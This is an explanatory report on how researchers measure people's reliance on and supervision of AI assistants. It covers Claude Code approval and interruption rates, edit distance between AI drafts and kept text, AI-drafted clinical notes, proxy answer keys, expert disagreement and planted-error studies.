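Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions, so the rise in automatic approval may not reflect growing complacency.

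Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and letting the agent run may be the only practical way to handle long tasks. The news site The Decoder was less impressed by the second figure, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

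A user's interruption rate can rise even as she intervenes less often. Suppose a new user works through 100 turns in which the agent makes 200 permission requests. She refuses 6 requests (3%) and interrupts 5 turns, so she stops the agent 11 times. Later she switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9 turns out of 100. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but she now stops the agent 9 times instead of 11. Whether she supervises it better or worse depends on which actions she stops, and the log doesn't show which ones she should have stopped.

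The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from casual users from the beginning, so the rise may partly reflect which users kept using the product rather than what they learned. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

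Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to correct them. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

People can also object after the agent has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but responded to 45.7% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the turns in which users objected. A language model classified these responses, so the figures are approximate. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work with it. This supports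 the view that people who delegate a lot still pay attention, but the higher rate of vulnerabilities in code written almost entirely by the agent suggests that they miss some problems.

If people catch only one dangerous command in seven when they approve each step, as in the experiment with planted commands, giving up manual approval loses less protection than one might infer from the approval log. The loss could still be serious if nothing replaces manual approval. In the sessions that Anthropic studied in February, full automatic approval meant that the user had waived manual review. The automated check introduced later reviews actions before they run, so a session without permission requests can now still include review.

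That change also makes logs from before and after it hard to compare. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An analyst who compared July with September would find many more sessions running without manual approval, including those of people who had never changed the setting.

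## Edit distance between what the AI wrote and what the user kept

An acceptance rate counts a suggestion the same way whether the user keeps every word or rewrites most of it. Edit distance captures some of that difference. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the AI's text into the user's final text. The character-by-character version is called Levenshtein distance. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such measures for writing, coding and planning, where an assistant seldom gives a single recommendation that a user could follow or reject.

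### Two edits to one line of code

Suppose an assistant writes a line that divides a total by a count:

`return total / count`

One programmer changes the AI's line `return total / count` to `return total / max(count, 1)`. If the count is 0, the original line makes the program fail by dividing by zero, while the new line divides by 1. Another programmer prefers short names and writes `return s / n`, renaming the variables everywhere else so that the program does what it did before.

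To find the distance between two texts, a computer fills in a grid. Each cell holds the lowest cost of turning the first few characters of the old text into the first few of the new one. It is the smallest of these:

- the cell above plus 1, for deleting a character
- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting a character
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 0 if the two characters match or 1 if they don't.

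This is the grid for changing "count" to "n":

| | (nothing) | n |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| co | 2 | 2 |
| cou | 3 | 3 |
| coun | 4 | 3 |
| count | 5 | 4 |

In the row for "coun", the last letter matches the new "n", so the cell has the same value as the one diagonally above it, 3. Deleting the "t" brings the distance to 4. Changing "total" to "s" takes another 5 edits, so the renaming takes 9. Preventing the division by zero takes 8 edits, which insert four characters before "count" and four after it.

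Long texts offer more to change than short ones, so researchers usually normalize the result:

normalized edit distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text.

This distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. The edit that prevents the division by zero has a distance of 8/28, or 0.29. The renaming has a larger distance, 9/20 or 0.45, even though it doesn't change the code's behavior. Edit distance measures how much text someone altered, not how important the change was. Replacing the 1 in the repaired line with a 0 would take only one edit, a distance of 0.04, but it would bring the failure back.

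Thresholds based on edit distance have the same weakness. In a GitHub Copilot study, Ziegler and colleagues counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance was below 33%. With the normalization used here, the repaired line would count as mostly unchanged, but the renamed line would not.

### Other units of comparison

Edit distance can also count tokens, which in code are names, numbers and symbols. It can also compare syntax trees, which represent a program as nested operations. In the tree for the original line, a return contains a division, which contains two variables. The table shows the same two edits measured in each unit, with a function call counted as one node of the tree.

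| Unit | Preventing division by zero | Renaming variables |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 8/28 = 0.29 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Tokens | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Syntax tree nodes | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Syntax tree nodes, ignoring variable names | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 |

Counting characters gives more weight to changes in long names than in short ones. Counting tokens avoids this, but gives a bracket or comma the same weight as a variable. Under a rule that treats any edit of 50% or more as heavy, the same edit can be light in characters and heavy in tokens.

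Syntax trees leave out spacing and line breaks, which often don't affect what a program does. If the comparison also ignores variable names, the renaming correctly gets a distance of zero, but so does swapping "total" and "count", which changes the answer. Comparing trees also can't show that two differently built programs do the same thing, so someone has to run them or reason about their behavior.

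For prose, researchers sometimes compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A paraphrase then counts as a small change even if few of the original words remain. But texts can have similar embeddings and contradict each other. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERTScore, a common embedding measure, rates two sentences as very similar even though an improvement enables a model to grow in one and the growth causes the improvement in the other. Levenshtein distance can also be small when a fact changes. In another of the paper's examples, correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K takes two substitutions in a sentence of 74 characters, a distance of 0.03.

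Fang and colleagues propose a measure that uses a language model to give factual and logical corrections more weight. On logs of people revising AI suggestions, its correlation with editing time was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. The improvement is modest, and editing time doesn't measure importance either, since an important correction can take only a second, as when a chemist who knows the right temperature fixes a wrong one.

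### Strong acceptance in Ansible Lightspeed

Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, used people's later edits to correct the acceptance rate for code suggestions. Lightspeed users describe a task in ordinary words, and the assistant suggests code, about six lines on average, in Ansible, a language for automating the setup of computers. The figures come from a small model that people used between April 2023 and May 2024, so they provide little evidence about current tools.

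The 3,910 people who used Lightspeed on more than one day accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. Their "strong acceptance rate" was 49.1%. This rate excludes suggestions that users deleted after accepting them or edited by 50% or more, and any whose module name they changed, because the module determines what action the code carries out.

| What users did with the suggestion | Suggestions | Share of total |
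|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and left it unchanged | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted it and edited less than 50% | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted it and edited 50% or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted it and deleted it | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Accepted it, edited it lightly and changed the module | 306 | 0.5% |
| Did not accept it | 21,161 | 34.1% |

Deletions account for 71% of the gap between the two rates and heavy edits for only 26%, so the choice of a 50% threshold matters less than it seems. Allowing no edits would give a rate of 40.0%, and allowing any amount of editing would give at most 53.5%.

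Sahoo and colleagues can't tell why people deleted so much of what they had accepted. They propose that users may have accepted suggestions in order to read them, because the gray preview text was hard to review, or may have been trying out different descriptions. The first explanation fits the Copilot users described in an earlier section who accepted code before checking it.

To measure how much a user had edited, the researchers split the suggestion and the final code into lines and compared them with Python's SequenceMatcher. It finds the longest run of consecutive lines that the two versions share, then repeats the search on the lines before and after it. It doesn't always find the smallest number of edits, but its results tend to look sensible to people. If the 50% is a share of lines, someone who corrects one digit on each of three lines out of six counts as having edited the suggestion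 heavily.

The rule about modules is meant to account for the importance of an edit, but it misclassifies some edits. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of these, they only shortened the name, for example from "ansible.builtin.debug" to "debug", which refers to the same module. The strong acceptance rate still counts these 346 as rejections.

### From correcting translations to correcting medical notes

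Researchers in machine translation were measuring corrections to machine output long before code assistants existed. Snover and colleagues introduced Translation Edit Rate (TER) in 2006. It counts edits to words, and moving a run of words counts as a single edit, known as a shift. The human-targeted version, HTER, compares a machine translation with the same translation after a person has corrected it:

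HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected translation.

If a translator replaces two words, adds one and moves a phrase, and the result has 21 words, HTER is 4/21, or 0.19.

A translator's job is to correct whatever is wrong, so a low HTER is reasonable evidence of a good translation, but weaker evidence of how much work the translator did. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, analyzed 1,047 passages that five translators had each corrected. Levenshtein distance correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 with the number of keystrokes, but only at 0.55 to 0.73 with editing time. Rereading a doubtful sentence and leaving it unchanged takes time without adding to the distance. TER had a lower correlation with editing time, 0.26 to 0.38, perhaps partly because it is a rate and long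 passages take longer to correct.

AI scribes have made similar corrections routine for doctors. The software listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes, based on the formula

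share of words changed = word-level edits ÷ words in the final note.

The median was 9.0%, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Taylor and colleagues describe this as the share of AI-generated words that changed, but they divide by the length of the final note. A doctor who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words deletes 200 words, which gives 200%. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives 67%. Cuts like this may be common, since *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) concludes that clinicians mostly compress and reorganize the AI's drafts.

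*Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a 2026 study in primary care, uses a different denominator, the minutes of recorded audio. It counts character edits and converts them to words at six characters each, so sixty character edits count as ten words whether the doctor replaced ten words or corrected one letter in each of sixty. None of these percentages can be compared with the others.

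### Why people edit a draft

People may edit a draft heavily even when it is good. The physicians at Davis also rated 356 drafts for omissions, invented details and other errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes. In family practice, where the lowest-rated draft scored 1.8 out of 4, the median change was 8.3%. Only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part, and the vendor had editing figures for 21 of their notes, so their habits may not be typical.

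The content of the edits gives a better idea of their importance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 1,804 word-level edits in notes from the University of California, Irvine. They grouped the edits into 713 passages and labeled each by what had changed. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, compared with 11.6% for terminology and 7.2% for style. Some consequential edits were very short. Adding "likely" before "due to" turns a definite cause into a probable one.

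Interviews with 30 clinicians at the same institution suggest that clinicians make many edits for reasons other than fixing errors (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen mentioned fixing inaccuracies, while 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. These figures count clinicians rather than edits, so they don't show which reason was behind most of the changes.

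Doctors also add information the AI did not have, such as a test result that arrived after the consultation. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied drafts from 30,000 consultations and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support. Several of the researchers worked at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe and has an interest in showing that edits don't always reflect software errors. Still, the same problem arises with any assistant that has less information than its user. An insurance clerk who adds a detail from a phone call to an AI-drafted letter increases the edit distance without correcting a mistake.

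Jeong and colleagues divide changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that serves a single purpose. Renaming a variable in ten places would be one atomic edit, although it might take fifty character edits. The purpose has to be inferred, and the language model they used for this can be wrong.

### Choosing which texts to compare

Saving the final text too soon misses edits that users postpone, while waiting too long includes changes unrelated to the AI. Ziegler and colleagues checked Copilot's suggestions after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, because they did not know how long to wait. They expected that accepted text would at some point become just part of the code, and that later changes to it would no longer reflect on Copilot.

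The doctor's signature is a natural point to stop comparing a medical note with the AI's draft. But Klang (2026) points out that people and software go on copying and summarizing signed notes, so small errors can spread through a patient's record. If a doctor notices a mistake at the next visit and corrects it in the new note, a comparison that stopped at the first signature will miss the correction.

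Edit distance also depends on which AI draft is compared with the final text. Suppose the clerk asks a chatbot for a letter, tells it to shorten the letter and then to soften the refusal, and sends the third version unchanged. The distance from the third version is zero, but the distance from the first might be 0.6, because she edited the letter by giving instructions instead of typing. Comparing the final letter with both versions would distinguish her from someone who sent the first draft unchanged.

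Moved text inflates ordinary edit distance. If a user moves a 100-character sentence from the beginning of a 1,000-character letter to the end, Levenshtein distance can count 100 deletions and 100 insertions, which is 0.20 when divided by the letter's length. Translation edit rate (TER) would count one shift. Devatine and Abraham use data compression. Their method places the edited text after the original and divides the whole into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already appeared. The distance is the number of phrases that the edited text adds, so a moved paragraph adds only a few, however long it is.

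The researchers tested this on 200 AI-written answers to accounting questions, each corrected by four experts who had reference material to copy from. When the researchers added this material to the AI's answer before making the comparison, so that pasted passages counted as reuse, the correlation with editing time was 0.81 for compression distance and 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. Without the material, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.68. Most of compression distance's advantage therefore came from including the reference material in the comparison.

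The reverse problem occurs when someone reads a suggestion, dismisses it and types the same words herself. The log records a rejection, although the AI's text is in the final document. An analyst can find such cases by comparing the document with every suggestion the user saw, including those she dismissed. Short or common phrases will match by coincidence, so it makes sense to require a minimum length and to check that she typed the words after the suggestion appeared. Even a long match may be text she would have written anyway, particularly in standard letters and routine code.

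Rejected drafts can be missing from the data. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compares about 98,000 sections of AI drafts with the final notes, after excluding sections whose final text was empty. This is reasonable in a study of wording, but an average edit distance from such data would describe only the drafts that people used. Suppose users discard 20 of 100 drafts and the other 80 have an average edit distance of 0.10. Counting each discarded draft as a distance of 1 raises the average to 0.28. It is clearer to report the share of drafts discarded and the average distance for the rest, because 0.28 describes neither group.

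### Drafts that nobody changed

In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 drafts unedited. They may have read these drafts and found nothing to change. Of the 356 drafts they rated, 68% received a perfect score, so good drafts could probably account for all the unedited ones. But 5.3% of the rated drafts had an error that could have caused serious harm. Taylor and colleagues had not yet linked the ratings to the editing figures, so we don't know whether physicians signed any drafts with such errors unedited.

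The number of drafts people edit is a poor guide to how carefully they check them. Suppose three doctors each receive 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a serious error. The first reads them all and corrects only the 10 with errors. The second signs all 100 without reading them. The third rewords only the openings of 30 drafts and misses every error. The third doctor would seem the most careful if we counted edited drafts.

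Some errors are also less likely to prompt an edit. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on AI scribes, notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. A draft that leaves out a symptom can read as smoothly as a complete one.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in how carefully physicians review AI drafts. A rise in unedited notes could also mean that the vendor had improved the software. To check, a hospital could have independent reviewers rate a random sample of drafts every month. If the drafts were no better but doctors left more of them unchanged, less careful reading would become a likelier explanation, although the doctors might only have stopped adjusting the style. A doctor who signs a long note two seconds after it appears can't have read it all, but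 planting errors in drafts would provide better evidence of how carefully doctors read than review times do.

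## When the right answer is uncertain or does not exist

A researcher who plants an error in a draft knows exactly what is wrong. Researchers rarely have such a reliable answer key for real decisions. The recorded answer may be only a proxy for the outcome that matters, experts may disagree about it, or the task may have many good answers.

### Proxies for the outcome that matters

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Abuse often goes unseen, so the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years, which the county does record. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) use this example in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* to argue that proxies distort measures of reliance. Workers reported overriding the tool partly because they were thinking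 about a child's immediate safety, not about a placement that might happen much later. A study that treated placement as the correct answer could count such an override as under-reliance even if the worker was right about the danger.

A proxy may be a poor measure of the outcome. A careful borrower can default on a loan because of a natural disaster, and arrest records omit undetected crimes. Judges sometimes override a high risk score for a young defendant because they think youth reduces culpability, while a tool that predicts re-arrest counts youth as a risk factor. The table shows how the scores go wrong in child welfare, assuming that the tool predicts placement perfectly and recommends an investigation whenever it predicts placement.

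| Serious abuse | Foster placement | Worker | Score based on placement | Judgment based on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Investigates | Under-reliance | Right to override |
| Yes | No | Doesn't investigate | Appropriate reliance | Followed bad advice |
| No | Yes | Investigates | Appropriate reliance | Followed bad advice |
| No | Yes | Doesn't investigate | Under-reliance | Right to override |

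Past decisions also affect the outcomes a tool learns from. Suppose that 40 of every 100 families with a certain kind of record would suffer serious harm without help, and an investigation prevents three-quarters of these cases. If workers have always investigated such families, the historical data show harm in only 10 of every 100, and the tool rates them as low risk. It advises against investigating the next 100, but the workers investigate anyway and again prevent 30 cases of harm. The tool's prediction looks right for 90 families, so the workers seem to have rejected correct advice 90 times. Guerdan and colleagues explain that workers consider how likely harm is under the decision they are about to make, while the tool estimates how likely it was under earlier decisions.

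In other settings, people learn the outcome only after one of the possible decisions. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court can observe re-offending only among defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. When a loan officer overrides the AI, the bank can learn whether she was right if she accepted an applicant the AI advised against, but not if she refused one it recommended. Reliance scores based on known outcomes can therefore show that she was too lenient, but not that she was too strict.

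Laboratory studies often avoid these problems by asking people to predict house prices or the nutrients in food. Past decisions have little influence on the answers, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that measures developed on these tasks may not work in courts or welfare offices. Their argument is conceptual, so they don't estimate how many real overrides have been misclassified.

Even a few misclassified cases can change the scores a lot. In the example with 100 decisions, the user kept her own answer 10 times when the answer key favored the AI. Suppose the key was a proxy, and a closer look shows that she was right in 5 of those cases.

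| | Original answer key | After correcting 5 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 15/25 = 60% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 6/10 = 60% | 11/15 = 73% |
| User's accuracy alone | 65% | 70% |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| User's accuracy with the AI | 76% | 81% |

Under the original key, the user seemed to do 4 points worse than the AI, but she actually did 6 points better. A company that trusted that key might have trained her to follow the AI more often. Guerdan and colleagues worry about this in particular, because organizations may pressure staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

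However, re-examining only the overrides biases the results in the clerk's favor, because the proxy may also be wrong in cases where she followed the AI. If 5 of her 15 apparent corrections also turned out to be errors, RAIR would be 10/15, or 67%, and RSR would be 11/20, or 55%. An insurer could avoid this bias by having experts review a random sample of all disagreements without knowing which answer was the clerk's.

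Some researchers try to construct a better outcome from the data. Guerdan and colleagues describe a method by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova that uses expert judgment where experts would predictably agree, and the recorded proxy elsewhere. The researchers then test the predictions against other outcomes they had set aside. The method assumes that experts who agree are probably right, so it can't correct a prejudice they share.

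### When experts disagree

Experts who review the same case may reach different conclusions. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that experts in dermatology agree only moderately even when they use histopathology (the study of tissue under a microscope), which doctors treat as the gold standard. Researchers usually combine several opinions into a single label by majority vote or a similar rule, so a diagnosis supported by two of three experts counts as much as a unanimous one.

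*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports accuracy separately for cases on which a panel of three dermatologists agreed, partly agreed or completely disagreed. These results are for one clinical dataset, and accuracy is the share of cases in which the top three suggestions included the reference diagnosis.

| Panel of three | AI's accuracy | Dermatologists' accuracy |
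|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| All disagreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

Dermatologists did much better than the AI only when the panel was unanimous. Whether a doctor should generally prefer her own judgment to this AI's therefore depends on how many of her cases are ambiguous. The lower accuracy in the last row may partly reflect the answer key, since no diagnosis had majority support. The paper reports that such cases made up 40.7% of the data, but the patient counts beside the percentages imply about 22%, so it isn't clear how common they were.

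The choice of experts who label the training data can also affect the AI's advice. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) trained an AI tool to recognize visual patterns of a common skin cancer, once using one dermatologist's labels and once using the consensus of several. The two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of test images, and in almost 13% they differed on two or more patterns. A doctor who always followed one version would often appear to reject the other's advice. Accuracy was 96.7% for deciding whether a lesion was this cancer but 82% for identifying the patterns, so the right answer may sometimes be more certain when the question is broader.

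The treatment of disagreement affects reliance scores. Suppose three experts review the 35 cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed.

| Experts who support the AI (invented) | Cases | User switched to the AI's answer | User kept her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 of 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 of 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A majority vote produces the original scores, but other standards don't.

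| Standard | RAIR | RSR | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% | 60% | 35 |
| Unanimous cases only | 75% | 75% | 16 |
| Each case divided according to the votes | 62% | 59% | 35 |

Using only unanimous cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it discards more than half of the disagreements, and the remaining ones are probably easier. The last row follows *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, which recommends measures that accept probabilities instead of a single label. A vote of two to one for the AI counts as two-thirds of a case in which the AI was right and one-third of a case in which the user was right. This keeps every case, but it treats the share of votes as the probability of being right, and three votes give only a rough estimate of that probability.

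An insurer might instead accept any answer that at least one expert supports. The user's final answer would then be acceptable in 31 of the 35 cases. This standard may be sensible for deciding whether to discipline a clerk, but it is too lenient for comparing two designs of an assistant.

A panel can also discuss each case until its members agree. Discussion helps when one expert has noticed a clause the others missed, but junior members may defer to a senior one. Recording each member's opinion before the discussion would show how much disagreement is missing from the final label.

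Careless labeling can lower RSR much more than RAIR. Suppose a user follows 80% of right advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice, and the AI is right in 25 of 35 disagreements. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, her expected RAIR falls to about 75%, but her expected RSR falls to about 57%. The AI was right in a large share of the cases labeled as AI errors, so her sensible decisions to follow it are counted as over-reliance.

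Reporting scores under several standards shows whether a conclusion depends on which standard is used. If a new interface raises both RAIR and RSR whichever expert supplies the labels, the experts' disagreement hardly affects the conclusion. An improvement that appears with only one expert's labels may reflect that expert's views. Separate scores are especially useful when experts disagree about principles. For example, an insurer's lawyer and a consumer advocate may interpret the same insurance policy differently, and a majority vote would depend on how many of each were on the panel.

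### What counts as relying on a piece of text

Medical diagnoses and insurance claims at least have a limited set of possible answers, but a person who asks for a letter or a plan can use some parts of the response and ignore others. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "unit of reliance" for the part a person relies on, which may be a word, a sentence or a general topic.

Suppose an assistant drafts a letter refusing to pay a claim for a carpet. The draft has 12 sentences and five facts, and follows a three-step plan of stating the decision, quoting the policy and explaining what happens next. One clerk rewrites every sentence but still refuses the claim, while another keeps most of the sentences but changes the decision.

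| Unit | First clerk keeps | Second clerk keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0 of 12 (0%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Facts | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Steps in the plan | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Decision to refuse | Yes | No |

If we counted copied sentences, the second clerk would seem to rely on the assistant far more than the first, even though she rejected its most important recommendation. Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because it would give the order of the paragraphs as much weight as the decision. A researcher needs to choose the relevant unit before looking at the results, or report each unit separately.

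Doctors also use AI drafts selectively. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians editing AI-drafted medical notes turned long paragraphs into bullet lists and moved information to other sections, so they could keep facts while discarding the structure. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians used AI drafts to reply to patients. In examples from the trial, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes. A count of retained words would include those pleasantries along with the medical advice.

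An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends RAIR and RSR to cases where the AI's prediction is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose an assistant correctly advises the clerk to pay for a burst pipe but wrongly explains that the policy covers floods. If she follows the advice and repeats the explanation in her letter to the policyholder, she decides the claim correctly but misleads the policyholder about what the policy covers.

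A person may adopt an assistant's plan or its framing of a problem but write everything in her own words, so the influence leaves no shared text. Researchers could detect this influence by randomly varying which plan the assistant suggests, and they would not have to decide which plan is better. If 60% of people shown plan A follow it, and 25% of people shown plan B follow plan A anyway, the suggestion made a difference of 35 percentage points.

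A good human response can be a misleading answer key, because an AI's reply may differ from it by being better as well as by being worse. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study that measured how closely AI replies to patients matched what physicians would write. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations and found that the AI's drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. However, Hu and colleagues' review includes a small 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues (not the team that recorded keystrokes), in which four primary care physicians rated GPT-4's replies to ten patient messages above those that providers had written. If the provider's reply had been the answer key, a doctor who sensibly kept GPT-4's version would have appeared to over-rely on it.

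### Judging reliance by what happens afterwards

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers consider whether the user achieved the desired outcome as well as whether the AI's output was correct. Their definitions cover most possible combinations.

| Relied on the AI | Achieved the outcome | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Appropriate reliance |
| Yes | No | Over-reliance |
| No | No | Under-reliance, if only relying on the AI would have achieved the outcome |
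| No | Yes | Not defined |

Measuring outcomes has a clear advantage for open-ended work. There may be no single correct letter for persuading a landlord to repair the heating, but the tenant cares whether the repair happens. Outcomes can also show that accurate advice was useless, which a fact-check would miss. This approach works best when the result comes quickly and has few causes besides the advice, as with directions to a station.

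Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by outcomes also applies here, because sensible decisions can end badly by chance. Suppose 100 tenants follow an assistant's plan that works 70% of the time, when their own plans would have worked 50% of the time. All of them made the better choice, but about 30 would count as over-relying under the outcome-based definition. Under the same definition, a tenant who sends the assistant's letter without reading it relies appropriately if the landlord happens to agree.

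The definitions require evidence that using the AI would have helped people who under-relied on it, but not that avoiding it would have helped people who over-relied on it. Some of the 30 unsuccessful tenants would have failed with their own plans too. Applying the same condition to both would be fairer, but researchers can't observe how an individual would have fared with the other choice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* avoids hindsight by judging a decision on the information available at the time. This requires probabilities and a payoff rule, which nobody is likely to have for advice about a marriage or a career. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers could drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance instead. Researchers could randomly give some of the tenants access to the assistant and compare how many in each group got their repairs.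 This would show whether access helped on average, but not which tenants had relied too much.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes immediately for factual tasks but perhaps days or weeks later for advice and planning. A longer wait gives consequences time to appear, but also gives other events more time to influence them. For example, someone who follows an assistant's career advice may later lose her job because her employer went bankrupt.

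Who defines the desired outcome also matters. A clerk may want to close a claim quickly while the policyholder wants a fair payment, and a person who receives flattering advice may be pleased with it until its consequences become clear. Satisfaction is an unreliable substitute for quality. In a 2024 survey by Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied source clicks), cited in Hu and colleagues' review, laypeople's satisfaction with replies to patient messages did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the replies' information and empathy.

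Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several measures, not only outcomes, and match them to the features of language models that make reliance hard to assess. The last column of the table adds the main problem each measure leaves unsolved.

| Difficulty | Proposed measures | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance develops over a conversation | Adoption across the session, influence at each turn | Separating the user's ideas from the AI's |
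| People use parts of an output | Edit distance, similarity of meaning, acceptance of each component | Choosing the components and their importance |
| Success differs between tasks | Task outcomes, completion of goals in a particular field | Separating the AI's effect from other causes |
| The task is subjective | Achievement of the user's goals, well-being, later behavior | Deciding whose goals count, and when |
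| Fluent text hides errors | Calibration curves, verification behavior | Knowing which outputs contain errors |

A calibration curve compares how often people rely on outputs with how often those outputs are correct. For example, people might follow 85% of answers in a category where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 80% in one where it is right only half the time. Their reliance would barely change with the AI's accuracy. Measuring that accuracy still requires an answer key, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors.

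### Planted errors

When researchers plant an error in an output, they know the right answer for that part and do not have to define the best version of the rest. Doctors may disagree about how to word a message to a patient, but they will agree that it should name the right drug.

Researchers can introduce an error into a sound draft by changing a fact, removing a warning or altering the recommendation. They can also select drafts in which they have already found a mistake. Other experts should confirm that the error is real and that the rest of the draft is acceptable. Otherwise, a participant might correct an unintended mistake and receive no credit. A pilot study can show whether attentive people are able to find the error. Some researchers control all of the AI's answers, and 7 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI. Others alter parts of a conversation,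 as Liu and colleagues did by inserting misinformation into a chatbot's responses.

The basic score is

detection rate = planted errors corrected ÷ planted errors shown.

A user who discards every draft would score 100%, so researchers also need

false correction rate = sound passages wrongly changed ÷ sound passages shown.

The two rates correspond to hits and false alarms in signal detection theory. Scoring should depend on the content of the final text, not on how much of the draft changed. Separating people who noticed the error from those who corrected it is also useful, because a doctor might notice an unusual dose but leave it unchanged, assuming that the software had access to a newer prescription.

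### Physicians and faulty messages to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

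| Result | Physicians |
|---|---|
| Missed each faulty draft | At least 13 of 20 |
| Sent a faulty draft without any edits | 35–45%, depending on the draft |
| Corrected all four faulty drafts | 1 of 20 |
| Considered the drafts safe to use | 75% |
| Trusted the AI's performance | 90% |

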